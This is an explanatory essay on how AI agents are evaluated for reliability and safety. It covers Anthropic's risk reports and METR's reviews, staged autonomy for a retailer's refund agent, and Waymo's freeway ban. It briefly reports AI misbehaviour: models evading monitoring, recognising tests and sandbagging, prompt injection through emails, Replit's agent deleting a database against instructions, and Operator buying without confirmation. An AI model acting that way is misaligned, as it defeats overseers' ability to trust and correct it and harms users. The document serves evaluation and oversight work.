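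New tasks are easier to find for the retailer's agent than for a public benchmark, because customers send the retailer thousands of refund requests every week. The retailer could have the engineers settle on one version of the agent, then test that version on the following week's requests while employees still approve every payment. Neither the engineers nor the agent could have seen those requests beforehand. If the agent failed, its next version would have to be tested on a later week's requests.

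## How do reliability scores compare with structured safety evaluation?

A reliability score measures how dependably an agent completes ordinary tasks. Structured evaluation starts from a specific harm, such as an agent sending a customer's bank details to a stranger. Evaluators work out how the harm could happen, choose tests and thresholds that fit, and write an argument linking the results to a conclusion.

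### Four kinds of structured evaluation

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. Most structured evaluations address at least one of these.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an agent is able to cause harm. Evaluators ask it to do something harmful in a safe setting, such as breaking into a practice network, and give it good tools and many attempts. If it still fails, they conclude that it probably couldn't cause that harm in real use. The relevant measure is pass@k, because one success may be enough to do the damage. An agent that breaks in on only 10% of its attempts is unreliable, but it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

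In an alignment audit, auditors look for signs that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They can put the model in situations where the intended goal and a plausible wrong one would lead to different actions, read its written reasoning, or examine its internal calculations. From this they infer what the model tends to do when it has a choice, but their conclusion is always uncertain because nobody can test every situation.

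In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, testers try to defeat an agent or the safeguards around it, for example by hiding instructions in a customer's email. One success proves that a weakness exists. If the testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, methods and time.

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The retailer might claim that its refund agent can't pay out more than $200,000 in a day. Two smaller claims would support this: the payment software rejects any refund above $100, and it stops the agent after 2,000 refunds. Neither depends on how well the agent behaves. Pan and colleagues describe a similar document, the reliability case, which also lists the changes that require new evidence, such as a different model or tool.

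### The argument in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. It is 186 pages long, covers February to July 2026 and rates four kinds of threat, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

One threat is that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, does catastrophic damage, most likely while working inside Anthropic. The company's main claims are roughly these:

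- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The flaws that Anthropic already knows about are unlikely to do much harm.
- A severe hidden flaw that affects a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely.
- Severe flaws that appear only in certain situations have a low expected harm.
- If a flaw did cause trouble, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

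Anthropic supports the claim about the hidden flaw by drawing on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. For the claim about the safeguards, it describes automated monitoring, isolated computing environments, and reviews of code changes.

The claims jointly support the conclusion, so it can be stronger than any one of them. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 5% chance of existing and the safeguards have a 40% chance of failing to contain it. If these chances are independent, the chance of both is 2%. But a model that could hide a flaw from its auditors might also be better at evading the monitoring. If the safeguards would fail 80% of the time against such a model, the risk doubles to 4%.

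Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It also has a separate review process before it uses a model internally. For deployment, the argument supports continued use of the models as long as each claim holds. If a later test found strong covert abilities, the company would know which claim had failed and which others it now had to rely on more. If a reliability score fell from 0.84 to 0.80, someone would have to examine its components to find out what had changed.

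A safety argument can also rest on a safeguard that isn't working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

### Where the report understated the risk

Another threat in the report is that AI speeds up AI research so much that people lose control of it. Tests of research ability used to be reassuring because the models failed them. According to ai.rud.is, the models had largely mastered Anthropic's best tests of this kind by August, so the company had to rely more on estimates of how much AI was accelerating its work.

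In the public version of the report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

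The public statement was therefore consistent with the company's central estimate but left out most of the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and judged that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

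So a long written argument had the same weakness as the score cut-offs described earlier, because its verdict also depended on which side of a line an uncertain number fell. METR's own work also relied partly on a composite score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR considered the index alongside interviews and internal company data.

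### The two approaches side by side

| | Reliability score | Structured evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | The agent is dependable on tasks like those tested | A named harm is unlikely enough in a stated use |
| Rare, severe harm | Counts only if it happens during a test | Evaluators look for ways it could happen |
| Attackers | Outside the Princeton score | Adversarial testing |
| Wrong goal, pursued dependably | Can score highly | Alignment audits, with uncertain success |
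| Cost | Mainly computing, once the tasks exist | Weeks or months of expert work |
| Time to notice a change | One round of tests | Often months |

Structured evaluation has the clearest advantage over reliability scores when harms are rare. The retailer would need decades of ordinary use to show that the agent leaks bank details less than once in 10 million requests. If none of the agent's tools can retrieve bank details, an engineer can establish in an afternoon that it can't leak them that way. But this rules out leaks only if the engineer has considered every way the agent could get bank details. For example, if customers sometimes type their account numbers into order notes that the agent can read, it could still leak them.

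Attackers make average results misleading. Suppose one wording in 10,000 persuades the agent to refund an order that doesn't exist. Among the retailer's 10,000 weekly requests, it would come up about once and cost at most $100. A fraudster who found it could use it 1,000 times in a day and take up to $100,000, yet the error rate on ordinary requests would be the same.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. The refund agent might have learned to offer store credit to everyone who doesn't insist on a cash refund, even when the policy entitles them to cash. If the simulated customers always insist, the agent passes every test, and its consistency and confidence look excellent. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user wants. An auditor could expose the fault by simulating one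 customer who doesn't insist, but would have to think of that test.

Public benchmarks are of little help in assessing the most extreme harms. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliable performance for 31.2%. None of the coverage went to evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

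That finding applies to the benchmarks in the analysis, and evaluators test some of these capabilities elsewhere. For example, the milestone tests of early Gemini models described earlier included acquiring resources without permission. But a score can't provide information about a capability that none of its tasks involve, however those tasks are weighted.

Reliability scores take much less work to repeat than structured safety evaluations. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) reports more than 500 benchmark runs across 14 models, or about 36 for each. Adding another model takes mostly computing time. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The retailer wouldn't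 need a study that large to check a refund agent, but it would still have to pay people who know how fraud works.

The difference in speed can matter as much as the cost. Anthropic's August ratings describe its models as of July 15, and METR published its disagreement on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. METR estimates that the length of software task leading agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it would have roughly doubled in between. A company can run its reliability tests on every new version before customers use it, although the score would reflect only changes that affect the tasks tested.

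### Models that recognise tests

An alignment audit is meant to show how a model behaves when it has a real opportunity to misbehave. If the model recognises the test, the auditor may see only how it behaves when observed. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August argument and accepts that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

An agent's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but abuses 5% of its other opportunities. Only about 30 of 300 test runs would provide useful evidence, and the chance that the agent misbehaves in none of them is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If it recognised no tests, the chance of a clean record in all 300 runs would be less than one in a million.

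Recognizing a test can distort capability results too, because a model might deliberately fail, which evaluators call sandbagging. Recognition affects ordinary reliability tests less, since an agent that doesn't know how to apply a refund policy can't apply it correctly just because it notices the test. But the agent might take more care to ask for confirmation, which would improve its record of following the rules.

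Evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. METR (2026) could see Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning when it tested the model before release. However, a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Monitoring real work avoids artificial scenarios, and Anthropic's report includes automated monitoring of internal use. Monitoring finds bad behaviour only after the model has had the chance to do harm, so it suits reversible actions.

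### Small samples and expert judgement

When tests become too easy, evaluators often fall back on opinion. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. According to the review, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of the autonomy tests were saturated.

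Sixteen people are too few to settle much. Even if they had been a random sample and had all given the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Its more basic objection, which a larger survey would not have addressed, was that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

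Later figures show that opinions can differ widely from the quantity of interest. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, because staff may set up an experiment faster but still have to wait for computing power or get no useful result. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

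A written argument at least gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. Anthropic revised its February report after METR's criticism, and METR reviewed the changes. Anthropic did the same with an earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed the versions from February 11 and March 3. Credal doesn't publish its weights, so a customer has no way to find this sort of mistake.

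### Who controls the evidence

Outside evaluators of a leading model usually depend on the company that built it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

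The misalignment section of the August report received a lighter review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it but couldn't check the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

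METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including to internal data on training and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received permission to try those models itself. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to say where redactions mattered, so readers know that the main conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

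The redactions are a disadvantage compared with an openly published score. Four readers found the error in Princeton's consistency formula because they could see the formula, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence in the same way. Publishing tests also has a drawback, since agents can look up the answers.

The terms for outside assessors improved in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but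 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms make it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but the company still has some control over which evidence the public sees. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the August report because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts when it didn't have to, but adds that this view assumes the company hasn't silently left out the worst ones.

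### Explaining past incidents

The table shows which metrics Rabanser and colleagues think could have given early warning of the Replit and Operator failures, and of a third failure involving New York City's chatbot.

| Incident | Proposed warning signs |
|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions | Severe violations; failure to respect the instruction when testers reword it |
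| OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation | Broken rules; unusual sequences of actions |
| New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice | Overconfidence; different answers to the same question |

The match is most convincing for Operator, because a rule that the agent must ask before buying anything is easy to state and a grader can check it in every trajectory. The sequence metric is a weaker warning sign, since an agent that never asked for confirmation would get a perfect consistency score.

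The published prompt-robustness metric would probably not be enough to detect a failure like Replit's, because one broken prohibition might barely affect overall accuracy. Testers would need tasks that give the agent a reason to delete a database, and would then need to vary how they forbid it. Such a test would already be close to structured evaluation because it is designed around one forbidden action.

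The outcome consistency metric would have missed the inconsistency in the New York case. Princeton University reports that the chatbot gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. Its outcome consistency would still be a perfect 1, because the metric treats all wrong answers as the same result. The score would have been lower only if some of the answers had been right.

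Two more of the team's examples raise similar doubts. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The team suggests that calibration tests would have revealed the chatbot's misplaced confidence, but comparing its answers with the policy would have been simpler. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations in 2023. The team proposes consistency metrics for this problem, but its score doesn't yet cover long sessions.

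Explaining an incident afterwards is also much easier than predicting one, because an investigator with twelve metrics to choose from will often find a poor result by chance. If an agent independently had a 10% chance of a poor result on each metric, it would have a 72% chance of at least one.

Looking only at incidents also hides false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents go on to cause a serious incident, and 9 of those 10 have a warning sign. A study of the ten incidents would make the sign look like an excellent predictor. But if 30% of the other 990 agents also have the sign, 306 agents have it in total, and only about 3% of those cause an incident. Pan and colleagues similarly point out that accounts of incidents can help engineers classify causes, but can't show how often failures happen without a record of how much people used the systems.

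### Which evidence predicts trouble after release?

Caban describes the relevant standard as predictive validity, meaning that a test result predicts how a system performs in real use. The comparisons discussed so far don't meet this standard. Bousetouane tested whether a release score predicted failures on further tests, which is useful but doesn't show whether the score predicts incidents among customers. The Princeton team analyzed past incidents rather than predicting new ones.

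A prospective study would record each agent's score before release, define in advance what counts as an incident, and follow all the agents, including those that never cause one. It would also record how many tasks each agent performed and how closely people supervised it. Companies may supervise low-scoring agents more closely, so those agents could cause fewer incidents than high-scoring ones even if they are in fact less dependable.

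Such a study is feasible for common errors. Suppose that high-scoring agents cause one incident in 10,000 tasks and low-scoring agents cause two. Researchers would need about 235,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If both rates were a thousand times lower, they would need about 235 million. They would also need many agents in each group, since one badly designed agent could account for most of the incidents in a small group.

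Predictions about catastrophes are even harder to check against experience. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 90% if the risk is 10%. One uneventful year is therefore almost no evidence of which estimate is right, and Anthropic's "low" rating could be badly wrong without anyone finding out from events.

Researchers can check the intermediate claims sooner. Anthropic's statement about the speed of its research was specific enough for METR to compare it with internal data within three months and find it too reassuring. An assessor who can test the models directly and try to evade the monitoring can also check the claims about covert ability and safeguards.

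## How can a score be used in a decision to expand?

The retailer can use a reliability score to choose which agents to test and to notice when an update makes one worse. It also has to know how many errors of each kind will reach customers before it lets an agent pay refunds without approval. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use good reliability results to justify releasing an agent too early, if they treat those results as sufficient rather than only necessary. A fall in R, or in one of its components, is still a good reason to postpone an expansion.

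### Choosing one class of refund

The retailer doesn't have to remove approval for everything at once. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose that companies assign trust to each of an agent's skills and not to the agent as a whole. They describe four levels:

- Shadow: the agent drafts actions, but none take effect.
- Assist: a person approves each action.
- Autonomous-sampled: the agent acts, and people check a sample afterwards.
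- Full: the agent acts freely, and people audit its work later.

An agent can have different levels for different skills. Some actions, such as refunds above a set amount, need approval no matter how well the agent does on other tasks.

The refund agent is at the assist level for all 10,000 requests a week, or 40,000 in a four-week month. The retailer could start with refunds of up to $100 for damaged items on orders paid for with a single card. Suppose these make up 3,000 requests a week, or 12,000 a month. All other requests, including those for gift-card orders, would keep the approval step. Past results can suggest which class to try first, but the retailer should judge that class on later requests because a good record may be partly luck.

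### A limit for each harm

The most common harm is a wrong refund, meaning one that the customer isn't owed or that has the wrong amount. Suppose each costs the retailer $80 on average, including the staff time to sort it out. An approval takes two minutes and costs $1. Without approvals, the retailer would still check a sample of finished refunds, at a cost of 25 cents per refund paid, so it would save 75 cents on each. But it would also lose the employees' checks, which catch 90% of errors. If e is the agent's error rate, the saving and the loss are equal when

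0.9 × $80 × e = $0.75, so e ≈ 1.04%

A limit of one wrong refund in 100 therefore comes from the retailer's own accounts.

Other harms are harder to price. A customer might mention that the broken bottle cut a child's hand. If the agent pays the refund but doesn't pass the report to a person, a dangerous product may stay on sale. Suppose one request in 1,000 mentions an injury, or 12 a month in the first class, and the retailer accepts about one missed report a year.

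| Harm | Most the retailer accepts per month | Evidence or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 120 | Audit of the agent's proposals |
| Missed injury report | 0.1 | Tests on injury reports |
| Refund sent to the wrong person | None | Payment software |
| Disclosure of bank details | None | The agent can't retrieve them |

The last two are hard constraints that ordinary software can enforce. The payment system sends money only to the card that paid for the order, rejects any refund above $100, and stops after 600 unattended refunds in a day, which caps the daily loss at $60,000. The agent can pay refunds on its own but can't refuse them, so an employee sees every refusal. Because each harm has its own limit, good results on ordinary refunds can't obscure a failure on a more serious harm.

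### Testing before the approvals stop

While employees still approve every refund, an auditor checks a random sample of 2,000 of the agent's original proposals in the chosen class, spread over four weeks. Suppose 11 are wrong, an error rate of 0.55%. The retailer should compare its limit with a confidence bound rather than this average, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. The lower 95% confidence bound on the agent's success rate is 99.09%, so its error rate could be as high as 0.91%. The class passes because this is still below the 1% limit.

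An agent passes the audit if it makes 12 errors or fewer. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 4% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.5% would pass 79% of the time, so the audit would wrongly hold back about a fifth of agents that good. The bound assumes that the next month resembles the audited one.

Random sampling would find too few injury reports, so the retailer writes 360 varied reports covering all kinds of refund. If the agent passes all of them to a person, the miss rate is at most about 0.83%, or 0.1 missed reports a month in the first class.

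The table shows estimates of how many errors would get past both the agent and any remaining approvals each month. The estimates assume that the agent gets 2% of all refunds wrong, and that employees catch 90% of missed injury reports and 90% of wrong refunds.

| Approval step | Wrong refunds (estimate) | Missed injury reports (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for all refunds | 80 | 0.03 |
| Removed for the first class | about 140 | 0.12 |
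| Removed for all refunds | 800 | 0.33 |

Removing approval for the first class would save about $4,200 a month after the cost of extra errors. Removing it for all refunds would lose about $28,000 a month, because the agent's overall error rate is above the break-even point.

### Sampling finished work and reversing the step

After approvals stop for the first class, auditors check a random 300 of its 3,000 refunds each week. The retailer decides in advance what will bring the approvals back:

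- a seventh wrong refund in one week's sample
- any missed injury report, or any refund to the wrong person
- a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the refund policy, until the new version passes the tests

At an error rate of 0.55%, the first rule would cause a false alarm about once in 12 years. If the rate rose to 2%, the rule would trigger in about 39% of weeks, and at 3%, in about 80%. If the order database went out of date and every refund that day was wrong, auditors who checked the sample daily would reach the seventh error on the first day.

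Larsen and Moghaddam would let a simple program lower a skill's trust level after a severe decline, but only a person could raise it. They don't say how results should otherwise change the level, so the retailer needs its own numbers. They also want a company to practice reversing an expansion before it expands further. Approving the retailer's 12,000 refunds a month takes 400 hours, the work of about two and a half full-time employees. If the retailer has dismissed those employees, it can't bring the approvals back quickly.

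### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, but their paper gives no thresholds. In the refund example, if employees catch 90% of errors, an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong still meets the 1% limit on errors that reach customers. If employees don't check its work, the agent's own error rate can be no higher than 1%, which takes about ten times as many error-free runs to demonstrate as a 10% rate.

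*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines four autonomy levels, from suggesting actions to working independently. Each level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark than the one below. An agent that passes gets a certificate, which becomes invalid if the agent's code, its model or the formal description of its field changes.

However, they give only one set of cut-offs, not one for each level. An agent that passes 95% of scenarios gets approval, one that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person to decide, and a lower score blocks release. If the refund agent were right only 95% of the time in real use, it would get 2,000 refunds a month wrong.

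Companies have tried parts of these proposals, but there is little evidence about how well they work. Larsen and Moghaddam argue for a design that nobody has tested against the alternatives. Tuan and Sanyal tested their method of generating scenarios but not the autonomy levels or the certificate. Their scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements on average, about half of the 95% that a certificate would require.

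In one reported real-world trial, an agent at a Vietnamese bank screened new customers in shadow mode. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then showed that the cause was a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The example supports running an agent in shadow mode first, though a single case can't show how often this catches such faults.

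Expansion by class is already common. About a third of the respondents with autonomous agents in VentureBeat's August survey had dropped human review for specific low-risk agents or changes, though the survey did not establish whether this reduced failures.

### When expansion changes what was measured

Removing approvals may change the requests the system receives. Once people learn that the retailer pays for damaged items without a human check, more of them may make false claims, and the audited error rate would no longer apply.

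The retailer might also split the job among three agents to handle more work, with one to talk to customers, another to apply the policy and a third to make payments. Even if all three use the model the retailer has already tested, the old results may not apply to the new system.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work into eight parts. One task was to write a program that read intensive-care records and decided which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

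The researchers made it impossible to meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 of the 28 and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how single agents and teams traded safety against cost. The researchers ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times.

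With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs, so they missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's results, or from the size of the gap on another task.

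Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. They used a language model to analyse the transcripts and found that teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. On the sepsis task, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers statistically accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

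Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents, but on the recommender it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently. If the retailer moves to a team of agents, it could make one agent responsible for the whole refund, but it would still have to repeat the audit and the injury tests.

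### Waymo's city streets and freeways

Waymo's self-driving taxis are an example of staged expansion. By November 2026, the company allowed them on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo's overall record was strong. Its published mileage for five areas adds up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

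An independent study of about 50 million earlier miles also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These rates are averages across cities. The one exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports.

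On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the company had already taken corrective action after similar incidents on May 18. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that after the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California.

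Each set of facts can justify a different decision. The crash record is good evidence for continuing to run the cars on city streets, since it covers a great deal of driving and compares Waymo with the human drivers who would otherwise make many of those trips. It is much weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo said in an earlier version of its analysis that its human benchmarks were for surface streets.

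The crash record would also have left out the failures that concerned California. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car crashed (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), so the incidents would not have counted as injury crashes. Even one injured worker would have changed the 82% by only about 0.1 percentage points. The department could act without a precise failure rate because the cars had repeated a dangerous error in places where people work on foot, despite the earlier correction.

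The order works like the retailer's reversal rules. It removes one permission, leaves the city service running, and stays in force until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

### The cost of waiting

Critics can fairly object that gates like these are slow and expensive. Tuan and Sanyal, who favour testing before release, argue that human approval creates bottlenecks and relies on reviewers who may lack the expertise. Delay can also cause injuries. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, stopping the whole service for four weeks would result in three or four more such crashes.

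At five minutes per proposal, auditing 2,000 proposals takes the retailer about 167 hours and costs $5,000. The retailer also gives up about $4,200 in savings while it waits, which brings the total to roughly $9,200. If it instead removed the approvals immediately and relied on weekly samples, and the true error rate turned out to be 2%, it would lose about $2,100 a week. The reversal rule would trigger after two or three weeks on average, so the total loss would be around $5,000, less than the audit's $9,200. If wrong refunds are the only concern, the critics are right, and the retailer should use a much smaller audit or none.

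That reasoning doesn't apply to a missed injury report or a car that hits a road worker, because restoring approvals afterwards can't undo the harm. The best reply to the critics is therefore to match each gate to the harm it prevents. The injury tests and payment limits have to come first, but they cost little and can run while employees are still approving refunds. Errors that cost little and are easy to reverse can wait for the weekly samples.

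A narrow restriction also limits the harm from delay. California's freeway ban kept the full safety benefit on city streets. The ban may still cause some injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often, but we can't tell how many from Waymo's estimate of one serious crash every eight days, because it covers the whole service. With a comparison of Waymo and human drivers on freeways, including how each behaves around construction, the department could better weigh those injuries against the danger to workers.
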